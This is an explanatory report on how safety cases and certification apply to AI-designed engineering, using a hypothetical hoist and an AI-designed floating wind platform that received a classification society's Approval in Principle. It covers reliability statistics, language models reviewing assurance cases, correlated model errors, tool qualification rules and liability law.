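With that change, the hoist's case rests on the claims in this table. The results come from the earlier examples, for the solid arm 25 mm wide and 65 mm high, and we assume that the workshop has done the 375 kg test.

| Claim | Main support | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The program computes a sufficient braking distance at every speed up to 500 mm/s | Proof | The speed reading may be wrong, or the answer late |
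| The hook stops at least 20 mm short if speed, delay and deceleration stay within their limits | Proof | A heavy load may speed up the hook before the brake grips |
| The brakes and sensors stay within those limits | Measurement | One fault may disable both brakes |
| The arm has a safety factor of 1.59, including jerks | Calculation, using measured alloy strength | Real jerks may be stronger |
| The arm holds 375 kg | Measurement | The delivered arm may differ from those tested |
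| The arm lasts 100,000 lifts | Measurement of samples, and judgement that they represent the arm | Scratches and corrosion may shorten its life |
| The delivered hoist matches the design | Measurement | The metal may have a hidden flaw |
| The list of hazards is complete | Judgement | There may be a hazard that nobody thought of |
| A 20 mm gap and a factor of 1.5 are enough | Judgement | The workers who bear the risk may disagree |
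| People stay out from under the load | Judgement, supported by training and barriers | Workers may ignore the rules when they are in a hurry |

Proof is the main support for only two of the ten claims, and the claim about stopping the hook is useful only if the measurements of the brake are right. The list of hazards affects everything above it in the tree, since a missing hazard has no branch and so no evidence to inspect. A certifying body with only a few days for its review should probably spend most of them on the claims that depend on judgement.

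Dividing the work between computers and people can create another gap. Tan points out that if reviewers look only at what the automatic checks don't cover, nobody examines a part of the requirement that is missing from both the list of automatic checks and the reviewers' list. For the hoist, a proof checker might check the program and an inspector the arm, while the people responsible for each check assume that the other one covers the bolts in the wall.

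### What failure-free tests can show

If each lift fails independently with probability p, the chance that n lifts all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 successful lifts in a row, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one lift in 1,000 fails.

Failure-free testing lowers the bound on the failure rate slowly. Meeting the aviation target of one failure per billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours. Running day and night, one machine would need about 342,000 years to accumulate them, and a thousand machines would need about 342 years.

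Demonstrating a target of one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours of operation. A fleet of 10,000 hoists, each running 500 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in about seven months, but the manufacturer would have to sell the hoists before it had this evidence.

These figures assume that each trial is a fresh, random sample of real use. If an inspector makes 3,000 lifts by repeating 30 different lifts 100 times each, and the program always responds to the same lift in the same way, there have been only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a safety system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software that fails too often in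 use can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

### What proof adds to testing

Regulators certify aircraft without waiting thousands of years for test results, and aircraft have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that there is other evidence besides the tests. Careful design, reviews and sometimes proofs give engineers reason to believe, before testing, that the system contains few or no critical faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with the test results.

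An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all those probabilities. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a 95% probability that the program has no dangerous fault. The calculation then uses whichever distribution of the other 5% gives the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general formula for that worst case. For a hoist program that has handled 3,000 lifts without a failure, the formula gives the figures in the last three rows below.

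| Belief before testing | No failure in the next 3,000 lifts | No failure in the next 30,000 lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 50% | 9% |
| 50% that the program has no dangerous fault | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 95% that it has none | At least 98.7% | At least 96.4% |
| 99% that it has none | At least 99.7% | At least 99.3% |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence ends with about 95.6% for all 100,000 lifts in the hoist's specification, so the tests add almost nothing to the long-term prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest approving a few machines for a short period first and extending the approval as failure-free experience accumulates. A manufacturer could start with ten hoists and a limit of 3,000 lifts in total.

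Someone still has to justify the 95%. A proof that the braking routine meets its contract is a good reason for a high figure, but it can't justify 100%, because the contract, the compiler or the sensors may be wrong. The calculation also doesn't apply to the brake itself, which may have no fault on the first day and wear out later.

Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst case depends on the prediction. After 3,000 good lifts, the worst failure rate is about one in 4,250 for predicting the next 3,000 lifts and about one in 12,300 for predicting the next 30,000. An assumption that is conservative for one claim may therefore be too optimistic for another. The formula also assumes independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

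### Confidence in the whole argument

A calculated failure rate applies only if the argument behind it is right. Bloomfield (2024) allows for this with a simple formula. Let c be the confidence that the argument is right, r the failure rate it supports, and r′ the highest rate if it is wrong. The expected rate is then at most

cr + (1 − c)r′

Suppose the hoist's safety argument supports a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, the assessor is 99% confident in the argument, and the rate could be one per thousand hours if the argument is wrong. The expected rate is about 11 per million hours, and about 10 of those come from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Collecting more evidence for the lower rate would hardly help. A backup brake that limited the worst rate to one per 10,000 hours would reduce the expected rate to about two per million hours, provided the brake didn't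 depend on the same mistaken assumption.

It is harder to say where the 99% comes from. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, build it up from the bottom of the tree, with a calculation that depends on how the claims combine:

- If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, multiply the doubts. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, their product is 0.5%, and the combined confidence is 99.5%.
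- If the claims cover separate hazards, take an average weighted by how much each hazard matters.
- If several things must all work, multiply the confidences. If the monitor, alarm signal and emergency brake each have 98%, the chain has about 94%.

They also multiply the result by the confidence in any side claim. If the assessor is only 90% confident that testing and analysis are independent, the 99.5% falls to about 89.6%. That is too harsh, because it is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and an extra analysis shouldn't make the claim less credible. For evidence that may overlap, their cautious rule is to use the larger of the two figures, which gives 95% without assuming independence.

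Critics doubt that such numbers mean much. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 earlier methods and found that all could produce implausible results. Averaging, for example, gives 72.5% for two claims with confidences of 95% and 50%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each with a confidence of 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the split is artificial. They also calculate confidence only after the argument has passed a logical review, which would reject a claim with very low confidence. This answers part of the objection, but the result still depends on estimated weights and percentages. They no longer recommend the formulas in their 2024 paper for general use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that practitioners also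 have to choose their own thresholds for sufficient confidence.

The numbers are more useful for comparisons within a case. If improving the mesh study barely changes the calculated confidence in the hoist, but changing the confidence in the hazard list changes it a lot, the engineer should spend the next week on the hazards.

### Cases that AI writes and reviews

Writing a case by hand can take months, so engineers have a reason to give the job to AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety mentions generating certification documents automatically. Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA quote that passage in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* as part of the "buzz" that led them to look for the science behind it. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies AI agents to an industrial case for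 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) automates the judging of AI-written doubts.

Yu and colleagues measured how well language models review cases. They had four models review four cases written by people, including one for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients. One of the researchers rated the 960 reviews. When the models were given step-by-step instructions, their reviews were usually informative. DeepSeek-R1, for example, flagged the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" as unsupported.

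Gemini 2.0 Flash found the same gap but also wrongly reported that the claim about underinfusion had no evidence, apparently because the two claims had the same label. All four models sometimes referred to things that weren't in the case, and none consistently found the parts that the case's writers had marked as unfinished. The models also criticised evidence in outside documents that the researchers hadn't given them.

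The models gave similar average scores to the cases but disagreed about individual ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. This is partly because there were few cases and the scores fell in a narrow range. The models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. The study couldn't measure what share of all the flaws the models found, because nobody knew how many there were. A better test would be to plant known gaps in a case and count how many each reviewer finds, much as Tan tested a geometry checker on deliberately spoiled drawings.

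Even if an AI could draft the case perfectly, engineers might lose something by not writing it themselves. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether the struggle helps make the cases good. An engineer who has to explain why the monitor makes up for a weak brake may discover that it doesn't. If an AI writes a fluent explanation and the engineer only signs it, the hoist may go into service with that flaw. But an AI could check every pair of assumptions in a 500-page case for conflicts, which few people have the patience to do. Engineers now have to justify using AI, and Bloomfield expects that they will one day have to justify working without it.

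### Why the designer shouldn't review its own case

Suppose one AI system designs the hoist's arm, then writes and reviews the case, without ever considering that loads can swing. It proposes a tall, thin arm that is weak against a sideways push, and it leaves sideways loads out of the list of hazards. In the review, it finds that the case addresses every hazard on the list. The design, the case and the review all agree, but their agreement is no evidence that the arm can withstand sideways loads.

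Using a different model for the review helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kim and colleagues, whom Tan cites, found that errors are highly correlated among larger and more accurate language models, even when the models come from different companies and have different designs. Goel and colleagues, whom Tan also cites, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better models should miss fewer flaws in total, but a second model may then add less protection than its own error rate suggests.

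Reviewers can miss far more flaws together when they tend to miss the same ones. If three reviewers each miss 10% of flaws independently, all three miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time. If instead half of the flaws each reviewer misses are ones that none of them can see, each still misses 10%, but all three together miss about 5%, which is 50 times as many. Adding a fourth reviewer who also can't see those flaws would barely reduce that figure.

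People who trained in the same field also share blind spots, so replacing one of the models with a person isn't always enough. Giving the reviewers different information and methods helps more. One team can list the hazards before anyone has seen the design, and another can look for ways to make the hoist fail without reading the argument that it is safe. The workshop can also run the finished hoist on ordinary jobs with nobody near the load, which would expose a hazard such as swinging loads even if nobody had listed it.

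## How certifying bodies handle AI-designed devices

Few AI-made designs have gone to a certifying body with their origin stated. The best-documented example is a floating platform for an offshore wind turbine. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao et al., 2026) describes how a system built at Zhejiang University designed the platform and how the China Classification Society (CCS) approved the concept.

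### A floating wind platform

The system, called The AI Engineer, combines a language model with ordinary engineering software. The model decides which program to run next, but it can call only permitted programs, and software checks the format of its inputs first. The design work went as follows:

1. The language model turned the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the classification rules into a structured specification for a platform that carries a 20 MW turbine.
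2. An optimiser coupled to a finite element solver found an efficient layout by removing material where the stress was low and restoring it where the stress was high.
3. The system enlarged the layout to suit the turbine. It kept the heights and multiplied the horizontal dimensions by the square root of the ratio of the new power to the old, with a correction. A 5 MW starting design would become about twice as wide.
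4. Another optimiser adjusted the diameters and wall thicknesses of the steel tubes over 100 rounds to minimise weight. The average tilt in operation could not exceed 5 degrees, and the calculated fatigue life had to be at least 75 years, three times the design life.
5. A simulator called Zwind calculated how the platform, turbine and moorings respond together to wind and waves, including extreme seas.
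6. The system produced drawings and a report, and a scoring program called the Automated Reviewer determined whether the search could stop.

When a step failed, the system chose from a list of remedies, such as refining the mesh or returning to an earlier layout. Another remedy, for a solver that did not converge, was to relax its tolerance. This may be harmless, but it permits a larger numerical error, so a reviewer should check the tolerances used in the final run.

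The design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt. TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration platform that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years, needs 278. The design therefore uses 8.1% less steel, or about 450 tonnes less for the whole platform.

### The dossier and the three rounds of questions

The researchers submitted their highest-scoring design to CCS with a dossier based on the society's checklist. It contained:

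- the design basis and a list of the codes that apply
- drawings of the general arrangement, hull, tanks and basic structure
- stability calculations for the intact and the damaged platform
- loading conditions, and analyses of the platform's motion in waves
- strength calculations and a classification of the structural members
- calculations and drawings for the moorings

A panel of CCS experts then asked three rounds of questions. The first round covered the overall rationale and the platform's stability, the second covered strength and fatigue under combined loads, and the third covered the moorings, extreme weather and how loads travel through the structure. The system had kept logs, solver input files and file hashes, so the researchers could trace a questioned number to the calculation that produced it.

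According to Yu and colleagues, all the questions were about the platform rather than the language model. CCS treated the submission much as it would one from a design office.

People did much of the work. Setting up the tools and calibrating the scoring program took about three person-months, and representatives of the project's owner supplied the site data. The researchers responded to the panel with further analyses and design revisions. The paper doesn't report how large the revisions were or whether the AI system made them, so the approved design may not be the one the system produced on its own.

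Detailed design and construction also remain with people. The system does not plan the welds, inspections or lifts in the shipyard. It can't run wave-tank tests, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the effects of breaking waves ultimately requires such tests or simulations that take a great deal of computing power. They add that showing that the platform would survive a typhoon requires a full-scale prototype.

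### What Approval in Principle covers

CCS gave the platform an Approval in Principle, a statement that a concept is feasible and complies with the relevant rules as far as anyone can judge at that stage. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), another classification society, uses the term in *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2023) to mean confirmation that a new concept complies with the intent of the most applicable rules, subject to a list of conditions. A "road map" then lists what the applicant must do and submit to obtain final approval. The owner must then keep that approval valid while the structure is in use.

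If the hoist went through this process, an Approval in Principle might cover the arm's proportions and the idea of braking 0.28 m from the end stop. It would not cover the bolts in the wall, the finished program or the hoist the workshop delivers.

Such approvals are fairly common, so the AI-designed platform has reached a stage that conventional designs reach regularly. DNV (2025), a Norwegian classification society, announced three for one Chinese shipbuilder on the same day. Lloyd's Register's *LR approves SHI's next generation SnapWind Float offshore wind design* (2025) reports one for a floating wind platform whose concept and basic design came from Samsung Heavy Industries' own engineers.

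A floating platform for a 17 MW turbine by the Chinese manufacturer Dongfang Electric illustrates the work that follows an Approval in Principle. According to Xinhua's *东方电气17兆瓦漂浮式风电浮体设计通过权威认证* (2026), CCS gave the concept this approval in September 2024. The engineers then revised the design several times using the turbine's real loads, and simulated fatigue at the tower base, the mooring attachments and the plates that damp vertical motion. They also tested the platform in a tank with wind, waves and currents. CCS approved the detailed design almost two years after the concept. This review also covered the power cable, machinery, fire protection and lifesaving equipment, but the approved design is only a basis for further engineering.

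### How far the platform supports the claims made for it

The 8.1% steel saving was calculated for a structure that nobody has built. Structures often gain weight between concept and construction, as engineers add stiffeners, access ways and equipment, so part of the saving could disappear. The paper doesn't make clear whether the figure describes the design before or after the revisions that followed CCS's questions. Two co-authors held senior posts on the TuQiang project, one as chief scientist and the other as chief engineer of the foundation. This gave the team good data for the comparison, but it also means that experts on the rival platform helped set up a system that Yu and colleagues describe as autonomous.

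The reported capital cost per kilowatt also fell by 8.1%, from ¥19,800 to ¥18,197. Multiplying TuQiang's cost by the ratio of the two steel figures gives exactly ¥18,197, so the lower cost was probably calculated from the steel and is not a separate advantage. The costs of moorings, cables and shipyard time don't necessarily fall in proportion to the steel.

The claims about the Automated Reviewer are weaker. It scores each design out of 100, and the search may stop when the score is at least 85 and no component is below 60. The submitted design scored 91 and was approved. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the threshold of 85 predicts a certifying body's decision.

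One approval can't show that a score above 85 predicts approval. Even if only 5% of the designs above that threshold were good enough to pass, a single submission would succeed one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such designs would pass, the researchers would need 29 approvals in a row. They would also have to submit designs that score below 85, because the threshold predicts nothing if designs on both sides of it pass. Many of the lower-scoring designs probably would pass, since roughly nine in ten of the existing approved projects that Yu and colleagues used to set the threshold scored below it.

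The score also measures mostly economic qualities.

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Steel used per megawatt | 30% |
| Cost per kilowatt | 25% |
| Capacity | 15% |
| Ease of construction | 15% |
| Fatigue life | 15% |

A design with full marks for steel, cost and capacity can reach a total of 88 with only the minimum of 60 for construction and fatigue life. The score doesn't include stability, strength or moorings. The system checks its limits on strength, fatigue and motion separately, and a design has to meet them before the search can stop. The platform is plausible as a safe design because of those checks, since the score mainly helps to choose an economical one.

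To show that the score agrees with professional judgement, Yu and colleagues compared it with a "regulatory" score for 11 existing floating wind projects. They calculated the regulatory score themselves from published DNV standards, and no regulator took part. The rank correlation was 0.717, where 1 would mean that both scores put the projects in the same order. With only 11 projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. They also report close agreement for 89% of the projects, but no whole number of projects out of 11 gives that percentage. Eight out of nine does, so the comparison may have left out two projects.

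The approval is still significant because an outside panel that could have refused it examined a structure laid out largely by software and, after revisions, had no unresolved objection to the concept. However, Yu and colleagues describe a review by questions and answers, and describe no separate simulation by CCS. The answers relied partly on Zwind, whose validation some of the same researchers had published. The system had also picked the highest-scoring design from many candidates, so the figures probably overstate the design's performance somewhat.

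### Earlier approvals of designs made by software

Whether the platform was the first of its kind depends on what counts as AI. NASA's slides on AI in aviation (2024) list the optimisation tools that Boeing used to design the wing, body and composite materials of the 787, which has carried passengers since 2011. An engineer would probably call those tools design software rather than AI, and people decided what to do with the results.

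The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a closer precedent. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that the latest standards replaced a scenario-based algorithm with risk models developed through machine learning. The aviation industry accepted the resulting table of scores as a finished product that was fixed before use and that outsiders could check.

No certifying body appears to have publicly refused a design because an AI system produced it. This is weak evidence of how certifying bodies would react to such a design, since applicants rarely announce a refusal and can withdraw a poor design before the body decides.

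### What the rules require

Most safety rules cover the product, the evidence for it and the organisation applying for approval. They seldom mention who or what made the design. The rules differ in how closely they regulate the process behind the product.

**Aviation** regulators control the development process closely, at least for software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts an industry standard, DO-178C, as one way to comply with the regulations. The standard sets objectives for planning, developing and verifying software, and lists the evidence that shows whether the applicant has met each one. More critical software has to meet more objectives. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* matches the FAA document as far as practicable, so developers face much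 the same requirements in the US and Europe.

An applicant could meet these objectives with code written by AI. The FAA also recognises a supplement on formal methods, so a proof like the one for the hoist's braking routine can count as evidence. But the FAA lets companies keep using processes based on the previous edition of the standard only if, among other conditions, the development environment has not changed significantly. Replacing programmers with a language model would presumably be a significant change, so a company that did this might not be able to keep its old process.

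The EU's **Machinery** Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces an older directive in January 2027. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, meet a list of safety requirements, compile technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity. These duties are the same whether a person or an AI system designed the arm. Among the safety requirements, a powered lifting machine must generally withstand a static load of 1.25 times its maximum load (250 kg for the hoist) without permanent deformation.

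For most machines, including a hoist that lifts only goods, the manufacturer makes this assessment itself. An AI-designed goods hoist could therefore be sold in the EU without any outside body reading its certification case. Some listed products need an outside assessment, including machines in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. That could apply to a hoist with a brake controller that keeps learning, but not to one that merely has an aluminium arm designed by AI.

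The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Certification process for vessels using innovative technology* requires the applicant, meaning the person or organisation seeking certification, to provide evidence at each stage. Certificates from a classification society can support the application. The applicant can't be an AI system but can submit a design that one produced.

Aviation regulators are also writing rules for AI, mostly for AI that operates as part of an aircraft or assists its crew. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends its technical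 guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present. If the hoist were installed in an aircraft, these documents would matter for a neural network that controls the hook, but they would matter little for a conventional arm or program that an AI system had designed.

Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement towards the end of 2024. It would tell applicants to disclose early any plans to use AI in their systems or in developing documents, and to discuss a route to certification. Disclosure is sensible even where only the product has to comply, because a reviewer who knows that the AI scored 1,000 arms can ask for a larger margin or a fresh check.

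The FAA roadmap also says that the older methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design. The FAA raises this as a problem for learned systems on board aircraft, and the unexplained hole in the hoist's arm presents the same problem.

### When the design tool itself needs approval

Aviation has long had rules for software that helps make other software. Tool qualification means showing that a tool is dependable enough for its results to count towards certification. Each qualification covers only one use in one project.

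Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* explains the central rule, which is that a tool needs no qualification if someone verifies its output in the way DO-178C prescribes. A company that reviews and tests AI-written code as thoroughly as any other code does not have to qualify the AI. If it wants to skip or reduce those checks because it trusts the AI, it has to qualify the AI.

The more harm an error in the tool could do, the stricter the tool's qualification must be. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, and level 1 is the strictest. The table shows the levels for the most critical software, with examples that assume the hoist is part of an aircraft.

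| What the tool does | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the final software, so it could insert an error | An AI system writes the braking routine, and nobody verifies the code | 1 |
| Checks the software, and its result also justifies reducing other work | A proof checker replaces some of the tests | 4 |
| Checks the software, and could only miss an error | A program measures which lines of code the tests have run | 5 |

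According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, testing at the strictest levels is nearly as rigorous as it is for the most critical flight software. A large language model seems unlikely to meet such a standard, because its developers have no complete statement of what it should do for every input, its answers can vary from one run to the next, and the supplier may replace it within months. A small proof checker is a much better candidate, and the standard's requirements for it are less strict. Existing rules therefore already favour the arrangement that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, in which a simpler program checks what the AI writes.

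EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September. A tool might not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Verification needs to be both full and independent. If an engineer checks the bending stress in an AI-designed arm but not whether the arm buckles, the verification is not full, and the workshop is relying on the AI for buckling. If the AI also wrote the program that calculates the stress, the check may not be independent either.

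Full verification is hardest when the error is an omission. Xcert AI, a finalist in an EASA competition for AI systems, helps engineers work through certification requirements. An engineer can easily check each requirement such a tool lists, but to find one it left out, the engineer has to go through the regulations, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

The same reasoning applies to the Automated Reviewer. As long as CCS examines the final design, an inaccurate score wastes time but does not put an unsafe platform into service. If CCS accepted a score of 85 in place of its own review, it would be relying on a tool that has been compared with CCS's judgement only once.

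More specific guidance is being prepared. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, lists two forthcoming standards. ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for machine learning, was due at the end of 2026. EASA's work plan for 2024 to 2027, set out in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also includes "Trustworthy AI tools".

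### Who signs and who is liable

An AI system can't sign a declaration or pay damages, so the responsibility has to fall on people and companies. Under EU machinery law, the manufacturer signs the declaration, and in aviation the applicant has to show compliance. In its roadmap, the FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person, partly because this makes it unclear who is responsible. The FAA says an AI system "is not accountable for anything" and that those who design and maintain it are responsible unless the law assigns responsibility to someone else.

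Yu and colleagues similarly want the engineer who submits an AI-made design to keep ultimate accountability, with the AI treated as a computational collaborator, not a legal author. They also want certifying bodies to be open about the AI's role in a design. Their plan for the platform included withdrawing the application if the certificate would have obscured that role.

The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans not prepared under their direction and control. What counts as direction and control is unclear when software has searched through thousands of platforms overnight. A reasonable minimum is that the engineer approved the requirements, chose the checks, understands why the final design works and was free to reject it. An engineer who only reads the AI's summary before signing would not meet that standard.

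Liability for injuries depends on the country. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a hoist's AI-designed arm buckles and injures a worker, the worker has to show that the hoist was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or explain how the AI arrived at the shape. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by blaming the AI.

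A manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. It would not help with the arm, because engineers have known how to calculate buckling for more than a century. A certificate does not rule out liability either, since a product can comply with the rules and still be defective.

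The liability of the company that supplied the AI is less clear. The directive treats software as a product and makes the suppliers of defective components liable too. A firm that sold the hoist maker a faulty control program could therefore be liable to the injured worker. An AI system that only helped to design the arm is probably not a component of the hoist, so the manufacturer could recover its losses from the AI's supplier only if their contract allows it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

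Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume the product was defective if it refuses. The AI's logs, the rejected arms and the checks someone decided to skip could all become evidence in the worker's case.
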